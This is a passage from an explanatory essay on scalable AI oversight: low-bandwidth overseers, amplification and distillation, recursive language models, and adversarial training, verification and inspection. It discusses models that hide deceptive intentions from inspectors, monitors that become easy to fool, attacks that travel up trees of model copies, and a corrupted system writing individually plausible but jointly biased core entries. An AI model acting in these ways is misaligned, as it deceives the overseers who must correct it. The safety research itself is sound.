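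But the errors were not fully independent. When the program accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, far more moves had two wrong answers in a row than chance would explain. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The team discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted and asked the model again. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had been wrong more often than right on any move, voting would probably have confirmed the mistake, and more votes would have made that more likely.

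This is strong evidence that many narrow workers can carry out a plan that someone else provides. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test this ability, which they call "execution" and distinguish from "insight", the ability to come up with the plan. In preliminary work on insight, they had some copies of a model propose ways to divide a multiplication of large numbers into two simpler tasks, while other copies voted on the proposals. They call the results promising, but leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide in this way, or that would take too much computation to divide.

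### Models that choose their own pieces

In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the model itself decides how to divide a long text. The text is stored in a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to search it, cut it up and send pieces to other copies of itself. The variable works much like a pointer in meta-execution, since the model can pass on the text without reading it.

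The environment shows the model only a shortened version of what its code prints. If the model can hold K tokens and each turn adds at most c, it gets up to K/c turns. For example, a limit of 100,000 tokens with 1,000 per turn allows 100 turns, and each turn can start any number of other calls. The system can therefore handle texts much too long for any single call. *Recursive Language Models* also reports that a small model improved quickly with a little extra training in this way of working.

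*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini used recursively did better than the larger GPT-5 used in the ordinary way on difficult tests with long texts, and each query cost less. The guide attributes this to models becoming less accurate as their input grows, even when it still fits in the context window, so reading less at a time can improve their answers. A human translator, by contrast, does worse without seeing the whole page. The result weakens the assumption that smaller pieces always reduce ability, but it doesn't show that the benefit continues down to pieces of ten words.

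The result is some evidence that models can work out for themselves how to divide a task. But the guide's example is summarising a large body of code by splitting it, summarising the parts and combining the summaries. The general approach to a task like this is obvious before the model starts. A model planning a city district would have to discover which questions to ask, and it couldn't do that by splitting up a document.

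*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) formally defines what a worker sees. Let **x** be the complete record of a computation and Π(**x**) the part the model can currently see. The function Π must satisfy Π(Π(**x**)) = Π(**x**), meaning that applying it to the visible part leaves that part unchanged. In a recursive model, the visible part is the current subproblem and the work on it so far. When the model finishes the subproblem, it passes only the answer back to the larger problem.

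In this notation, a low-bandwidth overseer is one for whom Π(**x**) can take only about 10⁸ values. Recursion keeps other branches of the tree out of view, but it doesn't impose this limit, since a subproblem can be as long as the model can read.

### How short the inputs were

Saunders equates 10⁸ inputs with ten words of typical English, which allows a rough comparison of these experiments. The figures below assume that a person reads 250 words a minute and that a word has six characters, including the space after it.

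| Worker | What the worker could read | Possible inputs | Who divided the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relay player | About 2,500 words in ten minutes | About 10²⁰⁰⁰ | The players |
| Judge of a subclaim | 400 characters of quotes, and the subclaim | More than 10⁵⁰ | Experts who had read the review |
| Copy of a recursive model | A passage, for example 1,000 words | About 10⁸⁰⁰ | The model |
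| Towers of Hanoi worker | An arrangement of 20 disks and the last move | About 10¹⁰ | The researchers |

The relay players were almost high-bandwidth overseers. Ought's judges read much less, but the number of possible inputs they could receive still far exceeded the 10³⁰ that Christiano considered "pretty unsafe". The physics debates probably exceeded it too, since 38 words of ordinary English are enough to reach that number.

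Only the Towers of Hanoi workers came close to the figure of 10⁸ that Christiano felt safe with. Each of the 20 disks can be on any of three pegs, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, legal arrangements. Nearly all of them have three possible previous moves, so there are about 10¹⁰ combinations of arrangement and previous move, 100 times Christiano's figure. A correct solution visits only about a million of these positions, and a simple program can check the model's answer for any of them.

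Pointers could reduce the number of situations much further. A standard strategy for an even number of disks alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed order and making the only legal move of another disk. A worker who follows this strategy needs to know only the top disk on each peg and whether the smallest disk moved last. With pointers to the disks underneath, the worker could face fewer than 2,300 situations. But like the table for long addition, this works because mathematicians have already solved the problem.

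### What a model brings to a short prompt

A trained language model also differs from the overseers Christiano had in mind because it has already learned so much before it sees the prompt. A good model can explain that "poser un lapin à quelqu'un" means to stand someone up, and no overseer has to work this out from the separate words or add it to a table. The Towers of Hanoi workers had similar help. Meyerson and colleagues put a strategy in every prompt, but it was the one language models most often suggested when they weren't given one.

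Saunders's lookup-table argument still applies to a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt, if only 10⁸ prompts are possible. But people would have to write the answers in an overseer's table and foresee what the table must contain, while the model's replies draw on a vast number of documents that it processed in long passages during training.

These results therefore can't show whether overseers who read only snippets could train a highly capable system. The models were restricted to short inputs only after they had been trained. In low-bandwidth oversight, the training signal must come from overseers who read only snippets, and no such overseer produced the knowledge that made these models useful.

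Designers could accept this and use a pretrained model as the worker. Given only a few words, the model would have many of the abilities that Dai expected the overseers to lose, such as recognising idioms. But the system would depend on answers that no careful person wrote, from a model that people may not understand. Dai objected to learning from an archive with ordinary machine learning for the same reason. A model might also react badly to inputs that would not trouble a person, so testers could not rely on what they know about human overseers.

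### Attacks that nobody planted

Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing work into tiny steps could make AI safer. A worker with one narrow job needs little information or access to the outside world, and people can check its work more easily. Workers that run independently also have less opportunity to cooperate in doing harm. These reasons resemble Christiano's, but the Towers of Hanoi experiment did not test them. The puzzle has no author who could hide a harmful message, and the program accepted only answers in a fixed format.

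Recursive language models would be a more revealing test, because they work on texts written by other people. A copy that reads a harmful passage can include it in its answer, and the copy above may then print that answer and read it. The environment shortens printed text to save space, but an attack of several hundred words can still fit if the limit is 1,000 tokens. So corruption could travel up the tree, as Saunders feared.

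Researchers could measure this without knowing of any real attack. They could secretly instruct every worker to stop cooperating after reading a certain 15-word sentence, hide the sentence in a long document, and give the group a task that requires the document. Workers who stopped cooperating would try to pass the sentence on. The researchers could repeat the task with reading limits of 10, 38 and 100 words to measure how many workers the sentence reaches under each limit, and how much worse the group does the task when the limit is tight enough to stop the sentence from spreading.

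## Cost and other ways to secure the overseer

Christiano points out that anyone can avoid building a dangerous AI system by building a spreadsheet instead. The hard part is making AI safe without giving up much capability. If low-bandwidth oversight produces far less capable systems than unrestricted training does, it fails to meet that goal, even if no attack succeeds.

Christiano gives two reasons for setting such a demanding target. First, researchers can often tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but they find it very hard to estimate how far an uncompetitive one will fall behind, and can easily be too optimistic. Second, using an uncompetitive method requires an agreement among competitors, and eventually among countries, because by default whoever accepts the most risk builds the most efficient systems. He expects society to accept some loss of efficiency, but a larger loss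 makes the agreement harder to reach.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides competitiveness into two parts. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the resulting system can do what people want advanced AI to do. Suppose a team is eight months ahead of its rivals and normally trains a system in four months. A method that doubles the training time leaves the team four months ahead, and one that triples it uses up the whole lead.

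The abilities that overseers lose by reading snippets, such as translation, affect performance. Splitting tasks into smaller pieces also makes training more expensive.

### How often to distil

Suppose each overseer sends out four subqueries, and a task needs ten levels of them before the questions are easy enough for the current model. Producing a single answer by working through the whole tree takes about 1.4 million calls. Distillation lets designers build the same ability in stages, because overseers in each round can consult a model that already does the work of the levels below.

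| Levels of delegation added in each round | Rounds of training | Calls for each training answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 21 |
| 5 | 2 | 1,365 |
| 10 | 1 | about 1.4 million |

Whichever row the designers choose, the finished model answers in one call.

A tighter limit on how much each overseer can read usually makes the tree deeper. If it adds two levels, running the full tree takes 16 times as much work, but designers who distil after every level need only two more rounds of distillation.

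Frequent distillation also reduces accuracy, because each round introduces some errors. Suppose an answer is right only if two answers from the level below are right, and each distillation makes 1% of the right answers wrong. The model then gets 99% of first-level questions right, 97% at the second level, 73% at the fifth and practically none at the tenth. To stay at 90% after ten levels, each distillation can spoil only about one right answer in 10,000. Even at that rate, accuracy would fall to about 66% after two more levels. Overseers can catch some errors by checking answers against each other, but every check adds calls.

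### An experiment with five puzzles

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, measured the cost of such training on five artificial tasks. In each, the model received a collection of facts and answered questions about it. It had to:

- apply a rule that rearranges 64 numbers up to 63 times in a row, and say where a given number ends up;
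- work out the value of a variable from a long chain of definitions;
- add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern;
- find the shortest distance between two points in a network of one-way links;
- find the label of the group that a point belongs to.

In the first task, the overseer might have to work out where the number 5 ends up after 32 rearrangements. It asks the model where 5 ends up after 16, gets the answer 41, and then asks where 41 ends up after another 16. For 33 rearrangements, it also looks up one more step in the facts.

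A short program took the overseer's place, since the researchers knew how to split up each task. They ran four processes at the same time:

1. The program answered sample questions with the model's help, and the researchers recorded all its decisions.
2. A second neural network learned to imitate those decisions.
3. This imitator answered many more questions, also with the model's help.
4. The model learned to give the resulting answers directly.

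At first the model answered at random, so the overseer could handle only two or three rearrangements, which it could look up. Once the model had learned those answers, the overseer could use them to handle four to seven rearrangements, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. The researchers began with small collections of facts and enlarged them whenever the model predicted at least 85% of its training answers.

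For comparison, the researchers trained models on correct answers computed directly. Amplification learned all five tasks with at most modestly more training steps, but it took about twice as much computation per question because the system had to produce its own training answers. The researchers ran this extra work on a parallel machine, which kept the training time the same.

The factor of two depends on how many times the model trains on each answer. Producing an answer took between three and ten calls to both the model and the imitator, and the model then trained on it about ten times, so producing answers took about as much compute as training on them. If shorter inputs made each answer take ten times as many calls, and nothing else changed, the total compute would rise from two to eleven times that of ordinary training.

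Christiano wants the share of computation spent on safety to shrink towards zero, which is also a stricter target than a constant factor of two. The finished model meets this target in use because it needs no helpers. In training, about half of the computation would still go to producing answers, however large the model, unless designers could reuse each answer more often.

### How much work the overseer had to do

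Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification needed from 6,000 calls to the program (for the chains of definitions) to 24,000 (for the shortest distances). At 30 seconds a call, 24,000 calls would take a person 200 hours, while ten million answers would take over 83,000 hours. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls, perhaps with a good language model as the imitator. But they thought learning how to split up a task would generally still take much less work than learning the whole task from examples.

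Hubinger describes another way to save human labour. The model can take the person's place for a fixed share of questions, or more often when it is confident. This weakens the case for a tested overseer, because some judgements would come from a model that nobody has tested in the same way.

Labour might be the easier cost of low-bandwidth oversight to reduce, because designers could use the same recorded answers to train many successive models. The cost per model would then fall, provided the answers did not need much revision.

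### A model that sees more than its overseer

The 2018 experiment comes closer to low-bandwidth oversight than the later experiments with language models, because the training answers came from an overseer that never saw all the facts. In the rearrangement task, the program received a starting number, the number of rearrangements and at most three answers. These can be combined in about 540 million ways, roughly five times the 100 million inputs that Christiano felt safe with. If the program discarded each answer after using it, it would face fewer than 14,000 situations.

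The model, by contrast, read the whole collection of facts. Christiano and colleagues note that it might learn to solve a task in a completely different way from the overseer, including by treating the problem as a whole. They consider this important because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient.

This might restore some of the abilities that overseers lose. If a slow group could eventually produce good translations from snippets, a model trained on them might learn to translate by reading whole sentences. It would then be as fast as a fluent translator, and perhaps have some of the skill. But the group's translations would have to be good, because a model trained on its mistakes would learn to repeat them.

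Letting the model read everything also made training about ten times faster, because the model processed each collection of facts once and then answered many questions about it. Restricting the model's reading as tightly as the overseer's would lose this speedup, but without that restriction the model needs some other protection against long inputs.

### What the puzzles could not test

The researchers say the experiment gives no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model can learn the messy ways in which people might do it. The program could always determine the next question. Every task also had a correct answer that a computer could find, which made success easy to measure but removed the main reason for using amplification.

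No one tried to corrupt the overseer either. The facts came from random generators, and the overseer was a program that followed a few fixed rules, so it could not be persuaded or blackmailed. It did check for some of the model's mistakes. When looking for a route, for example, it used a table to check that the first point the model proposed was linked to the starting point, and returned a question mark if it wasn't. An overseer judging whether a plan leaves the user in control cannot look up the answer in a table.

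Choosing the training questions was also easy in the puzzles, because each task had only a few kinds of subquery. Some were smaller versions of the original question, and others were different questions, such as which point comes first on the route between two others. The model must practise on every kind of subquery that may come up, as well as on the questions people care about. In low-bandwidth oversight, many subqueries would be fragments that no user would ask, such as "does [a] depend on [b]?", and the designers would have to make sure the model had seen enough of each kind.

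Christiano and Shlegeris released their code but did not intend it for reproducing the results. Saunders and another developer later adapted it so that it would run.

Christiano and colleagues still thought the method would probably work on real tasks, because a group of copies only has to do somewhat better than a single copy of the model. In their example, ten copies together perform 10% better than one. If distillation lost nothing, performance would more than double in eight rounds. If distillation lost 10% each time, the model would end each round about 1% worse than it began, so the method would still need accurate distillation.

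They also compare the group to a human organisation, which often does better than any of its members. Copies of a model don't compete for promotion, and they can work one after another on tasks that people would need to do in parallel. The researchers outline how a group might compare two designs for a public transport system by asking separate questions about usefulness, cost and risks, each leading to further questions. But the comparison with organisations favours high-bandwidth oversight, since people in organisations read each other's reports.

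### Securing the trained model instead

Designers could avoid the drawbacks of short inputs by letting the overseer read freely and focusing on making the final model secure. According to *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Christiano considered low-bandwidth oversight the most likely way to secure the overseer. But he thought that training the final model to behave acceptably in the worst case might also make a high-bandwidth version secure, even if the overseer had weaknesses.

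In February 2018 he described three kinds of technique for this. They are meant to prevent a model from using its intelligence to do harm, not to prevent honest mistakes.

In adversarial training, another system searches for inputs that make the model do something catastrophic, and the model then trains on those inputs. The search may miss some of them. Christiano imagines that it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. The 25th then takes about a year and the 35th about a thousand years, so a computer a thousand times faster finds only ten more in the same time. The world is much more complicated than any training process and may cause many failures that the search didn't reach.

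Verification would replace the search with a proof that no input leads to a catastrophe. Such proofs are difficult for large models, and nobody can write down exactly what counts as a catastrophe. Christiano suggests using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the definition. Designers could verify a faster model against it, use the result to build the next trusted overseer, and repeat this in each round of amplification. They would still need something trusted to start from. One of his suggestions is an explicit core for reasoning, so verification might also depend on solving one of the hardest problems of low-bandwidth oversight.

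A commenter feared that verification would need far too many calls to the definition, perhaps orders of magnitude more than training does, and that the ratio might get worse in complicated environments. Another participant replied that this need not be true in general, because verification might add little overhead if many models avoid catastrophe easily and the intended task takes almost all of a model's capacity.

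The third approach is to look inside the model. Christiano illustrates it with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. In tests, the humans always solve the problems faithfully, but if the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

Christiano thinks inspection has a reasonable chance of revealing this kind of failure, because training builds intelligence only into the parts of a model that do something during training. A model that intelligently does harm under rare conditions probably has to use some of those parts, so inspectors could study it on ordinary training data without having to guess the rare conditions. But if they repeatedly train away every fault they can see, they may end up with a model whose remaining faults they can't see. Christiano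 advised that if a team is unsure of its methods and finds one potential catastrophe, it should treat the finding as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Hubinger describes how to build such checks into amplification. In one version, the amplified overseer regularly inspects the model for deception or other catastrophic behaviour. In another, which he calls relaxed adversarial training, the model is trained both to imitate the amplified overseer and to reduce that overseer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The inspector is always at least as strong as the system that the model learns to copy. However, the model may become stronger than that system, and even a weaker model might hide its intentions. If models are so hard to understand that they never pass inspection, the method stops being training competitive.

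Inspectors can make their job easier by looking for a simpler property that rules out deception. Hubinger suggests checking that a model chooses its answers by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the ideal tree of humans would say, without considering the answers' consequences. Such a model would have no reason to deceive its inspectors. It might also give more useful answers, because a model that chose answers for their consequences could simplify them to make the reader easier to predict.

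### Why short inputs might still be needed

All of these techniques depend on someone recognising a catastrophe. If a high-bandwidth overseer reads an output that corrupts its readers, the overseer may approve it, and the search would then not count it as a failure. Training would leave in place or even reinforce the behaviour that the limit on reading was meant to prevent. Christiano thought worst-case techniques were much more likely to work with an overseer considerably smarter than the model, but intelligence alone does not make the overseer secure.

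Low-bandwidth oversight also needs these techniques, because distillation can introduce weaknesses that no overseer had. It is therefore easiest to justify if worst-case training works with a secure overseer but fails with an insecure one. If worst-case training works with both, designers don't need to split tasks into phrases. If it works with neither, secure overseers won't be enough to make the final model safe. Christiano listed the difficulty of worst-case training among the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with ordinary machine learning might be impossible.

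Saunders mentions a more modest use for high-bandwidth oversight. If no better method were ready, developers could apply it to limited tasks for a limited time, and use the time gained to work on one that scales. They would need to know how far they could push it before it failed. Limiting its use lowers the standard for security, because a system used for two years on a few kinds of task receives far fewer inputs than one that takes over most intellectual work.

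### Letting one system write the core for another

A commenter on Saunders's post suggested combining high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight, because people may not be clever enough to write a core for reasoning even if one would work. Designers could first train a high-bandwidth system, then have it write the core or oversee a low-bandwidth system. They would use the less secure high-bandwidth system briefly, for one well-defined job, and the more secure low-bandwidth system for everything afterwards.

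Another commenter asked how this would deal with attacks, since a corrupted high-bandwidth system could write a core that contained the attack and would then corrupt the people who checked it. A reply suggested that a smaller system might be safe enough. Perhaps a tree of 10²⁰ overseers would very probably suffer a security failure, while a tree of 10¹⁵ would not and could still write a good core.

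Limiting the size of the tree can keep the risk low if the failure rate is low enough. If each copy has an independent 10⁻¹⁸ chance of being corrupted, a tree of 10¹⁵ copies has a 0.1% chance of containing a corrupted one, while a tree of 10²⁰ would contain about a hundred on average. But designers could not establish such a low failure rate by testing. A hundred million tests without a failure support about 330,000 calls at a 1% risk, and the smaller tree is three billion times that size. The estimate also covers only chance failures. If the material the copies consult contains an attack that works on all of them, a smaller tree is safer only if it is less likely to encounter that material.

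People might be able to check a core that they couldn't have written, as another participant proposed. Unlike people who inspect an ordinary long document, they could safely examine the core one entry at a time if short phrases cannot corrupt a careful reader. They could reject plainly wrong entries, such as one that treats a car as a pet.

It would be much harder to detect a core whose entries are all reasonable individually but cause harm together. For example, a corrupted system could write thousands of entries that each slightly favour one kind of source when sources disagree. Each would look like a defensible judgement, but their combined effect would be to trust whoever controlled those sources. To find this, the checkers would have to study how the entries work together, either by reading more than one at a time or by relying on a group that does.

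The hybrid therefore moves the security problem to the beginning of the project, when designers could take special precautions. They could keep the high-bandwidth system away from outside messages and ask several separately trained systems for competing cores. These steps would help against accidental corruption and planted messages, but not against a weakness that all the systems learned from people.

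### Oversight of newer AI systems

More recent proposals for amplified oversight also use AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In one, two copies of a model debate before a human judge, pointing out flaws in each other's answers. Its designers hope to break every question that is too hard for the judge into easier ones. They acknowledge that people may be systematically biased even on the easier questions, and suggest modelling the bias and correcting for it.

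The proposal aims to make an AI judge safe by using the previous generation of AI, once aligned, to judge the next. This judge would inherit its safety from its predecessor, while Christiano's low-bandwidth overseer would get its safety from a tested limit on reading. In a forum discussion, one participant objected that no current model is fully aligned, and expected each generation to be at most as well aligned as the last. Another thought alignment could improve or worsen, because a more powerful model is also better at finding inputs on which it would misbehave, so its successor could train on a wider range of situations.

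The second participant also expected debates before such a judge to serve as audits once people were using the system. These would take place after an agent had acted, so nobody would have to stop it in the middle of a task. This keeps the cost down but cannot prevent an irreversible mistake. The first participant worried that a cheap monitor used to choose which cases to review would become too easy to fool as models grew more capable.

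Another forum participant had the impression that amplification had become a less popular way to make models more capable. They thought language models don't reason well enough to improve without limit by consulting copies of themselves, so companies mainly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. A reply suggested that one reason is that a person who thinks about a question for longer keeps and develops intuitions about it, whereas a new copy gets only what the last one wrote down. Overseers who read ten words at a time would receive even less, unless their stored messages could replace those intuitions.

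If programs can check answers in areas such as mathematics and coding, developers there have less reason to build a training signal from human judgements. This may partly explain why a reader found so little recent discussion of security amplification, although nobody has shown that it does. To be competitive, a safe method would have to match the systems these developers produce.

Christiano and colleagues distinguished three sources of training signal: a program, a person, and a process that can do more than one person can. They proposed amplification for tasks that need the third, such as setting economic policy and securing large computer networks. Automatic checks can't determine which policy is best, so success in mathematics doesn't remove the need for such a process. But a company could train a model on problems with checkable answers and then use it for policy advice. Clients who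 compared it with a system trained on snippets might choose the more capable one without being able to tell which gave safer advice.
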